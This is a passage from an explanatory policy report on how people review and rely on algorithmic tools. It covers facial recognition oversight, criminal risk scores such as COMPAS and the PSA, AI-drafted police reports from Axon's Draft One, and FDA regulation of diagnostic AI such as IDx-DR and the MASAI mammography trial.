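On November 4, 2026, the UK government announced a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, after consulting the public from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single independent body that would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance, and enforce standards.

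The new body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government also plans to introduce a statutory code of practice for police and require independent bias testing. A new retrospective search algorithm, which the Home Office describes as highly accurate and without bias, will be available to forces from 2027.

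Better software should reduce how many innocent people searches return. It could also make officers more willing to accept a match without checking it, and over-reliance was one of the problems the inspectors found. The announcement does not specify what further evidence an officer needs before acting on a retrospective match. The statutory code could specify this, which would make a breach easier to identify than a failure to make "reasonable enquiries".

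William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked for more detail. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he said oversight must include powers of audit, inspection and compliance. He also asked whether the new body would have enough resources and what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. An injunction against a whole force is drastic, so a regulator may hesitate to seek one over a few badly supported arrests. Routine inspection of case files would be more likely to find those arrests.

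### The records an audit needs

To test a lead-only rule, an auditor needs a record of every search, including those that police ask another agency to run. Each record should include the original image, any changes to it, the collection searched, the candidates returned, and who reviewed them. Without the original image, an auditor could not tell that an investigator had substituted a photograph of someone else.

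The auditor also has to follow each search to its result, which could be a rejected candidate, an unexplored lead, a lineup or an arrest. The record should show whether the case ended in a conviction or a dismissal. It should also include unexplored leads, because a police force can avoid wrongful arrests by ignoring all matches but would then leave solvable crimes unsolved.

An auditor would need the date and source of each piece of evidence against the suspect. Suppose a case file contains a match, a witness's choice from a lineup and a phone record that places the suspect near the crime. If police held the lineup because of the match, only the phone record is independent evidence. If they then obtained that record a week after the arrest, they had no independent evidence when they made the arrest. The auditor would also look for evidence that the match was wrong, such as Trevis Williams's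 height.

Searches that nobody logged won't appear in a search log, so an auditor should also draw a random sample of arrests and trace each one back to when police first had the suspect's name. Even if the auditor checks 100 randomly chosen arrests that followed a match and finds that all had independent support, the true rate of unsupported arrests could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A sample of 300 would lower that ceiling to about 1%. Detroit had one lead in 2025, so an auditor who reviewed the whole year there would learn almost nothing about how often detectives follow the rule.

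## Risk scores at bail and sentencing: advisory, not determinative

A judge may use a criminal risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime, as one of the reasons for a decision, whereas a detective may use a face match only to decide where to look next. Usually, the score must not determine the judge's decision. The *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) study of Virginia's courts lists 27 states that use such scores at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or allows them.

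### How a score reaches the judge

Most risk scores are simple sums of points. Developers study the records of past defendants to find which facts tended to precede a new arrest or a missed court date, and assign points to each. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent tool for bail decisions, uses nine factors. Local policy usually attaches a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, to each range of totals. A judge can accept the total as an estimate of risk and still reject the recommendation, which also depends on how much risk a court should tolerate.

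Researchers often test a risk score by measuring how often a person who reoffended had a higher score than a person who did not. Random guessing would give 50%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports figures from 64% to 73% for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The scores are better than guessing, but they rank many pairs of people in the wrong order.

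### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by a company then called Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

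The report carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to consider them at sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

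Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determinative factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

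These limits are hard to apply together because a judge who decides that someone cannot live safely in the community will usually send that person to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limits in a separate opinion, writing that a judge may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. However, the dictionary definition of "consider" that she quoted includes weighing, so a score that a judge only considers can still decide a close case.

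The court also required every background report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and to warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
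- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
- its developers designed it for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions go to the judge who makes the decision, whereas police warnings about face matches often stay in a detective's file. But the cautions don't include guidance on how far to discount the score. A judge who learns that some studies raise questions about race still doesn't know whether a particular defendant's score of eight should be a seven or a four.

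### Weighing a secret score

Loomis's main complaint was that he could not challenge his risk score without seeing how it was calculated. Without that information, a judge also has difficulty deciding how much weight to give the score. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the trial court did not even know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

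The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that Loomis could at least check what went into the scores. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests, and the company explained in its guide that the scores depend largely on criminal history. He could also use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. Loomis had seen everything the judge saw, unlike defendants in earlier cases who were sentenced using reports that the defence never saw.

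Checking the inputs can reveal a wrong number of arrests but not a bad formula. Loomis and the state, for example, disagreed about how the COMPAS formula used gender. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state argued that it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not establish which account was right, but concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the ruling, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool.

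A judge could give a risk score sensible weight without knowing the formula if there were good local figures on how often people with each score reoffend, but Wisconsin had no study providing them. Publishing the formula without those figures would have helped the defence look for errors, but the judge still would not have known how far to trust the score.

The Supreme Court also had little evidence for its finding that the scores had not determined Loomis's sentence. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the trial judge said that it would have been the same without the scores, and that he had used them to corroborate his own findings. But arrests raise the score, so a judge who considers both counts the arrests twice. A score based largely on criminal history therefore does not independently corroborate a judgment based on the same history.

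Most judges could give reasons for a sentence other than the risk score, so an appeal court can rarely tell from those reasons whether the score added several months. To find out, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without scores.

### What judges did with the scores

A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override that default. The median judge did so about two-thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia. A judge may agree that a defendant is low-risk and still require bail, as security or for fear of blame if the release goes wrong. In interviews for the Virginia study, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have.

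Virginia's legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state calculated risk scores for many people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. If the score was below a cutoff, the sentencing form was marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter jail term. Judges could disregard the recommendation without explaining why, because a sentence within the ordinary guidelines range was still acceptable.

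*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff for recommending diversion with those just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, although they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

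The researchers also compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders the tool did not cover to account for other trends. Incarceration did not fall overall, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

The disappointing result may be partly because the tool was weak. When one person who reoffended was compared with one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score only 57.9% of the time. For a more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with much more data, the figure was 59.1%. Judges also had aims other than preventing crime. They gave young defendants shorter sentences than older ones with the same score. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they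 consider the young less blameworthy.

Judges also varied a great deal in how they used the scores, as Garrett and Monahan found from Virginia's sentencing data in *Judging Risk*. In their survey, judges were divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing at all.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by as much as 300% when it was high and left the range unchanged when it was low. Yet average sentences for rape fell after courts began using the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made leniency less politically risky for judges, since they could point to it if the person later reoffended.

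Kentucky and Virginia did not choose at random which cases would have scores, so other differences could have affected the results. In a trial of 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues arranged for judges to receive the PSA's assessment in a randomly chosen set of cases and to decide the others without it. When judges had the PSA's recommendation, they followed it 70% of the time. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA did not significantly change how often judges were too lenient with people who went on to reoffend or too strict with people who did not. The same was true within each sex and racial group.

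The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without seeing the recommendation. The trial could also have missed a small effect. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes the researchers measured, so if the cases were split evenly between the two groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They also discuss an older analysis of 22 studies, which found 37% lower odds of incarceration with risk assessment. That would cut an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. This effect is more than modest, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Virginia study and the Dane County trial, which had stronger designs, found much smaller effects. The evidence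 also comes from a few tools and mostly from American courts, so a better tool might have a larger effect.

### Why judges depart from scores when detectives accept matches

Judges often reject what a risk score recommends, while the police in the known wrongful arrests accepted a face match and gathered little other evidence. One likely reason is that a judge already has the charge, the defendant's record and the lawyers' arguments, and could decide without the score. A detective with a blurred picture of a stranger may have no suspect without the match.

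The comparison is rough. The wrongful arrests became known because police had accepted a bad match, while the studies of risk scores include ordinary cases. Still, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on scores. The more pressing question in court is whether judges reject the scores they should.

### When an override improves a decision

Frequent overrides show that judges feel free to disagree with a risk score, but they don't show whether the overrides improve decisions. In a hypothetical case, a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants, but the judge jails 40 of them. Of the 60 released, 12 reoffend, which is 20%. If the 40 in jail would have reoffended at the same rate, the judge stopped 8 people from reoffending by jailing 32 who would not have, which is no better than choosing 40 defendants at random. If half of the 40 would have reoffended, the judge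 was good at spotting risk that the tool missed. The court's records would be the same in both cases, because nobody can observe what people in jail would have done if released.

Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened under both choices. One method uses courts that assign cases to judges at random. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would jail, and how those people behave after release indicates how the defendants jailed by stricter judges might have behaved. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in a 2018 study of bail decisions, counting mainly missed court dates. In their simulations, following an algorithm could reduce such failures by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Stricter judges jailed more people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants.

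Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found that following the PSA's recommendations would have produced more errors than judges made on their own, particularly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have reoffended. Judges may therefore improve many decisions by overriding the PSA, but they could make decisions worse by overriding a more accurate algorithm.

The value of an override also depends on who makes it. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted misconduct poorly.

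A court that counts only how often judges depart from a risk score won't see which defendants gain or lose from those departures. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, even after accounting for differences between judges. On the same comparison, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter. Unrecorded differences between cases could explain part of either gap.

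In the published study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed Virginia's tool. They found that fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people would have received longer sentences. The 2019 version estimated that strict compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 4-point increase that actually followed the reform. Reoffending rates alone cannot show whether the judges were right to resist, because a sentence must also reflect how much punishment a person deserves.

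## AI-written police reports: a draft until an officer signs

A risk score remains separate from the judge's decision, so anyone reviewing a sentence can see what the score was. An AI-written police report, however, is only a draft until an officer checks and signs it, and then the same words become the officer's own account of what happened.

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. It uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a written narrative, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group.

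### From recording to report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how an officer gets a draft report. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads its audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft after entering the type of incident, how serious any charge is, whether there was an arrest, and a length of about 200 to 800 words. If the agency allows it, the officer can also type or dictate extra details for the software to include. The draft is written in the first person by default, so it contains "I" statements that the officer has not yet made.

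Draft One does not analyse the video, so a gesture or an injury appears in the draft only if someone mentioned it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon advises officers to describe what they see as they work. These descriptions fill gaps, but they can also turn an officer's guess into a stated fact. If an officer says "he's reaching for something" and the video shows a man scratching his side, the model receives only the officer's words.

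Background sounds can also mislead the model. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing nearby, and the draft report stated that the officer had turned into a frog, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). An officer would notice that error before signing, but might miss one that looks ordinary. According to EFF, a suspect might say "yeah" only to show that he is listening, and the draft could record it as agreement or even a confession.

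A mistake like that could affect a case long before trial. Prosecutors use police reports to decide what charges to bring and what plea to offer. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so a court may never compare the report with the recording. If the case reaches trial, the officer may reread the report before testifying, and the defence lawyer will look for differences between the report and the testimony. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted in a California Senate press release, said that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

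Officers may also use AI for the statements of probable cause that judges rely on. The Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025) reports that many police chiefs at a 2024 conference were concerned that officers had already started doing this.

### What an officer must do before signing

Axon tells officers that they are responsible for reviewing the draft, and Draft One has several features meant to make them do it. Where the transcript lacks information, the draft contains a blank marked "INSERT". The software won't submit a report with any of these blanks left in it, but an officer can delete a blank without filling it in.

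Agencies can also have the software plant absurd errors, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. One of Axon's examples is a spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". An officer who finds such an error has at least skimmed the text, but might still miss a plausible mistake. SmarterArticles contrasts a suspect who reached toward his waistband with one who reached into it. Even a careful reader could miss that difference without clearly remembering the movement or rewatching the video.

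Another optional setting requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. At the lowest level, an officer must change about 40 words in a 400-word draft. Filling in blanks, deleting words and moving words all count towards the minimum, so an officer could meet it without checking any statement the software wrote. If the draft is already accurate, the officer has to alter correct text.

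Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail, believe it accurately represents their recollection, and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Agencies can reword the statement. At agencies that use another company's records system, officers copy the text into that system, and they can copy up to half of it in small pieces before Draft One prompts them to sign.

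By default, Draft One won't write a narrative about a felony or an incident that led to an arrest, but agencies can lift those restrictions. The software also relies on the officer's description of the incident, so an officer who is blocked could change the description and try again. The software logs this but does not prevent it. EFF also reports that a bug let officers get around the safeguards at least three times, and that Axon disclosed this to police in Frederick, Colorado.

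Police who use the tool generally accept that it makes mistakes and rely on officers to catch them. The City of Boulder takes this position on its website. Heber City's police kept using AI after the frog incident but added more review.

These safeguards have no effect when an officer uses an ordinary chatbot. In Seattle, a complaint accused a sergeant of using ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). The sergeant acknowledged using AI, and the department had no AI policy of its own.

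### Time saved and accuracy

Axon claims that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) says officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, so halving that could free up to a fifth of their working time.

Ian Adams and colleagues concluded in *No Man's Hand* (2026), cited in *From Weapons to Events* (2026), that AI does not speed up police report writing. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months, found that it saved no time and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). EFF describes the research as mixed, with some agencies reporting no savings and others praising the tool.

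Even a large time saving would be hard to interpret, because it might come from the tool writing the routine parts or from officers no longer checking the facts. An officer can read a 400-word draft in about two minutes, but comparing it with a half-hour recording could take longer than writing the report unaided. A fair test of speed would therefore also count the errors left in the signed reports.

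There is little public evidence about those errors. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (June 2025), a brief for prosecutors, pointed out that outsiders could not assess the tool because there were no public test results. Axon has better information. Its *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme, which agencies can leave, in which a language model compares drafts with the reports officers submitted and summarises the changes. Such comparisons could show how much officers edit the drafts, which no public study appears to have measured.

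### Disclosure laws and a prosecutor's refusal

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in effect since May 7, 2025, requires a report with AI-generated content to carry a disclaimer. The report's author must also certify that they read it and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require agencies to keep the draft. A 2026 bill to extend the law to other kinds of AI passed the state Senate 28–0 but did not pass the House, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

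California's SB 524 requires more than Utah's law. It has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, each report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report fully or in part. The officer's signature must verify that the facts are "true and correct", whereas an officer in Utah certifies only that they reviewed the report. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI processed.

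SB 524 sets no penalty for an agency that fails to comply, and it does not address whether a court may still use the report. It covers only software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it might not apply to an officer who types notes into a chatbot.

A Virginia bill would require agencies to mark AI-written passages, where technically feasible, and to log any changes after the first draft. That would make it much easier to see what an officer contributed. In February 2026, legislators postponed the bill to their next session, according to VPAP's *HB1294* (2026).

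The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused AI-written police reports. Its September 2024 memo to police, obtained by GeekWire, described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Casey McNerthney, a spokesperson, told FOX 13 Seattle that the office did not want a simple AI error to spoil good police work. The memo left open the possibility of accepting AI-assisted reports once the technology improves, but EFF still listed the ban in its review of 2025. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

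A ban like King County's works only if prosecutors can tell which reports AI helped to write. When EFF asked police in Lafayette, Indiana, for a list of such reports, they replied that they could not produce one. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which puts a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, used a keyword search to find more than 3,000 from about four months.

### The missing first draft

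EFF's most important finding, in July 2025, was that Draft One did not keep its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window, there was no record of which words came from the software. An Axon product manager had told police that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys.

Another Axon manager argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every version either. EFF replied that the officer is the only author of those versions, while Draft One's text comes from Axon. EFF has the better argument, because a defence lawyer can ask officers why they wrote a sentence, but an officer who accepted an AI-written sentence may not know why it is there.

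Draft One, as it worked then, could not have complied with SB 524. Axon has since added a setting that keeps the original draft, planned for release in December 2025, and links the change to new legislation in its guide. The setting is off by default, so agencies elsewhere may still not keep drafts. Agencies can also choose to delete drafts along with the footage, but Axon warns against this if they must keep reports longer than footage.

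Suppose an auditor compares 200 signed reports with the recordings and finds 10 serious errors. If the first drafts contained 10 errors, the officers caught none of them, but if the drafts contained 1,000, the officers caught 99%. The signed reports could be identical in both cases, so the auditor would need the first drafts to determine whether the agency had an accurate tool and careless officers or a very bad tool and careful officers.

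Axon saves only the text from before the officer starts editing, not the details the officer typed or dictated beforehand. If the draft includes a claim that isn't in the recording, a reader can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it. The draft also doesn't show whether the officer checked, or even read, the sentences left unchanged.

### What the signature changes

Under SB 524, a draft "shall not constitute an officer's statement", but the signed report can. An officer can therefore turn the software's draft into their own statement by typing their name, without changing a word. Unlike a face match, which stays a lead even after human review, a signed report can be evidence for an arrest because it counts as the account of someone who was there.

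The officer's memory might not be an independent check on the draft. Suppose an officer vaguely remembers a suspect saying "yeah", reads in the draft that the suspect admitted taking the money, and signs. Months later the officer rereads the report and sincerely testifies that the suspect confessed. The prosecution then appears to have both a written report and a witness, but the confession in each comes from the software's interpretation of one word. The Seattle oversight office lists the possible loss of human memory as one of the ACLU's reasons for opposing AI-written reports.

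Officers could guard against this by recording what they remember before they see the draft. Draft One lets them dictate details at that point but does not store the dictation, so agencies would have to keep it separately.

Better records would also protect accurate reports. In Arizona, a judge released a drunk-driving suspect after learning that an officer had used AI. With better records, the judge could have compared the first draft with the recording and the signed report to see whether the tool had changed the officer's account.

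## AI in diagnosis: tools that prompt a clinician and tools that decide

A police department can decide for itself what a face match may count as, but in medicine a regulator makes much of that decision before a hospital can buy the software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses medical images. It reviews each product for an intended use, which is the purpose its maker states in the label, instructions and marketing. The same analysis of a scan could serve as an alert, a second opinion or a diagnosis, and the intended use determines which of these the maker may sell it as.

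A device's intended use mainly binds its maker, unlike a police policy, which binds the officers who use the software. The FDA does not generally regulate how doctors practise, so a doctor who treats an alert as a diagnosis usually breaks no FDA rule.

### Sorting, marking and describing images

The most limited kind of radiology software changes only the order in which doctors look at images. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) allows it to notify clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but not to highlight any part of the image or remove a case from the reading queue. Every patient still gets the usual care by default. The FDA created the category in 2018 for Viz.ai's ContaCT, which alerts specialists to possible strokes.

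If the software misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan, so the patient loses only the chance of faster care. A false alert can harm other patients, because moving one patient up the queue moves others down. The FDA lists this risk, along with the risk that doctors will use the alert to interpret the image. The second risk is hard to remove because a radiologist who knows why a scan was moved up already expects to find something, even though the software has marked nothing on the image.

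Medical image analyzers direct the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. Another category of software describes how suspicious a lesion is, for instance with a score. Under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinician still makes the diagnosis and decides what to do about it.

The intended use also determines what the maker has to prove. The maker of an alert must show that it helps with triage, for example by getting urgent scans read sooner. The maker of software that describes lesions must show that doctors read images better with it than without it. None of the police policies described earlier requires comparable evidence that detectives identify suspects better with a face match.

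Newer products do more of the doctor's work. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a breakthrough designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale. A radiologist who signs such a draft would be in much the same position as an officer who signs an AI-drafted police report, except that the radiologist can look at the X-ray again.

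### IDx-DR: a result without a doctor's reading

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is easiest to treat before the patient notices it. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina to detect it. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image. According to Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), a summary of a later version's clearance, the patient should see an eye specialist if the system detects more than mild disease, and otherwise be screened again in 12 months.

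Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider images and more detailed scans of the same patients for an independent reading centre to grade. The trial enrolled 900 people, and the researchers could compare the system's result with the reading centre's grade for 819 of them.

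The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it caught, was 87.2%, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7%. The sensitivity was above the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below it. Forty participants had no complete grading from the reading centre, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The researchers' affiliations include IDx, which developed the system.

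A positive result from IDx-DR works much like a lead, while a negative one is closer to a decision. In the trial, 65 of the 238 positive results were false, but an eye specialist would discover those mistakes before treating anyone. Of the 581 negative results, 25 were wrong, or about 1 in 23, and those patients, most of whom had less urgent disease, might wait a year to be checked again. When the researchers used only photographs to identify people whose sight was in danger, the system caught 37 of 38. When they also used detailed scans, it caught 47 of 51.

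A rule requiring an eye specialist to confirm every negative result would catch some of these errors, but it would defeat the purpose of the system. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many the alternative is no examination. Specialists miss cases too. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly caught on average 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same standard.

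The system is authorised only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and a negative result does not mean that the eyes are healthy. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. A specialist looking for diabetic damage might have noticed the enlargement. The system gives no result if the photographs are too poor. This happened to 33 people whom the reading centre had graded, and 10 of them had diabetic retinopathy, so a clinic that ignored the missing result would send home patients who needed care.

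When a tool replaces the doctor's reading, it is unclear who is responsible for a mistake. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as innovative but exceptional. Other companies, including AEYE Health and Eyenuk, now have clearances in the same category, according to the FDA's *TPLC* database of device records.

### Decision support that a doctor can check

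The FDA does not regulate some medical software as a device, because a health professional is supposed to check its output. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they are not meant to "rely primarily" on it.

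The first criterion excludes all of the radiology software described above from the exemption, no matter how well the software's output is explained. The exemption also does not cover advice to patients, so a chatbot's disclaimer that it is not for medical use is partly a claim about how the law should classify it.

"Rely primarily" resembles a sole-basis rule but is somewhat stricter, because a doctor could have a second, minor reason for a decision and still rely primarily on the software. The test concerns what the maker intends, though, not what the doctor does. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, makers should describe in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and should tell the doctor about missing or unusual data for the particular patient. The maker of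 exempt software may need to test whether doctors can use this information, but need not show that they do, or that they make better decisions as a result, even though the exemption depends on the doctor's judgment. Makers of software that describes tumours do have to show that doctors make better decisions with it.

Urgent decisions fall outside the exemption because a doctor would have no time to check the software's advice. The FDA explains that automation bias gets worse under time pressure and can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking may therefore avoid review, but it may not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

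The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 version, software was a regulated device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a disease. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include some risk scores and software that recommends a particular antibiotic.

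Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), both lawyers, point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the legal criteria, so the FDA could resume enforcement. They add that the agency now appears to expect less detailed explanations from makers, and that it made the changes without asking for public comment. They welcome some of the flexibility but worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

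A good argument for the change is that a list padded with unlikely diagnoses wastes a doctor's time without making the right one easier to check. But a doctor who receives one recommendation can accept it without the comparison that choosing from a list requires. The new policy therefore relies more on doctors reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

### How radiologists respond to suggestions

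Two experiments published in 2023 shaped the debate over whether doctors treat a prompt as a suggestion or as a decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

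When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose correctly only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced group 25%, and even the most experienced group only 46%. These figures show how much a wrong suggestion can reduce accuracy, but they do not predict error rates in a clinic, because a useful system would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

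In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history improved diagnoses, but on average the AI predictions did not, because radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case either to the software or to a radiologist than to have them work together.

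Both results can be true, because a radiologist may give the software too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI prediction as if it were independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray looks like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Detectives make a similar mistake when they treat a witness's choice from a lineup as independent of the face search.

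The software in these experiments is several years old, and taking part in an experiment differs from treating patients. More recent evidence comes from a large trial in routine breast screening.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which examinations needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI or ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

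The software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to consider. At least one radiologist read every examination, and radiologists decided which women to call back. The marks were therefore prompts, but a low score had an immediate effect because it removed the second reader. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload.

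*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the full results. The main measure was interval cancer, which the paper defines as breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. A rise in these cancers would have suggested that removing second readers was dangerous.

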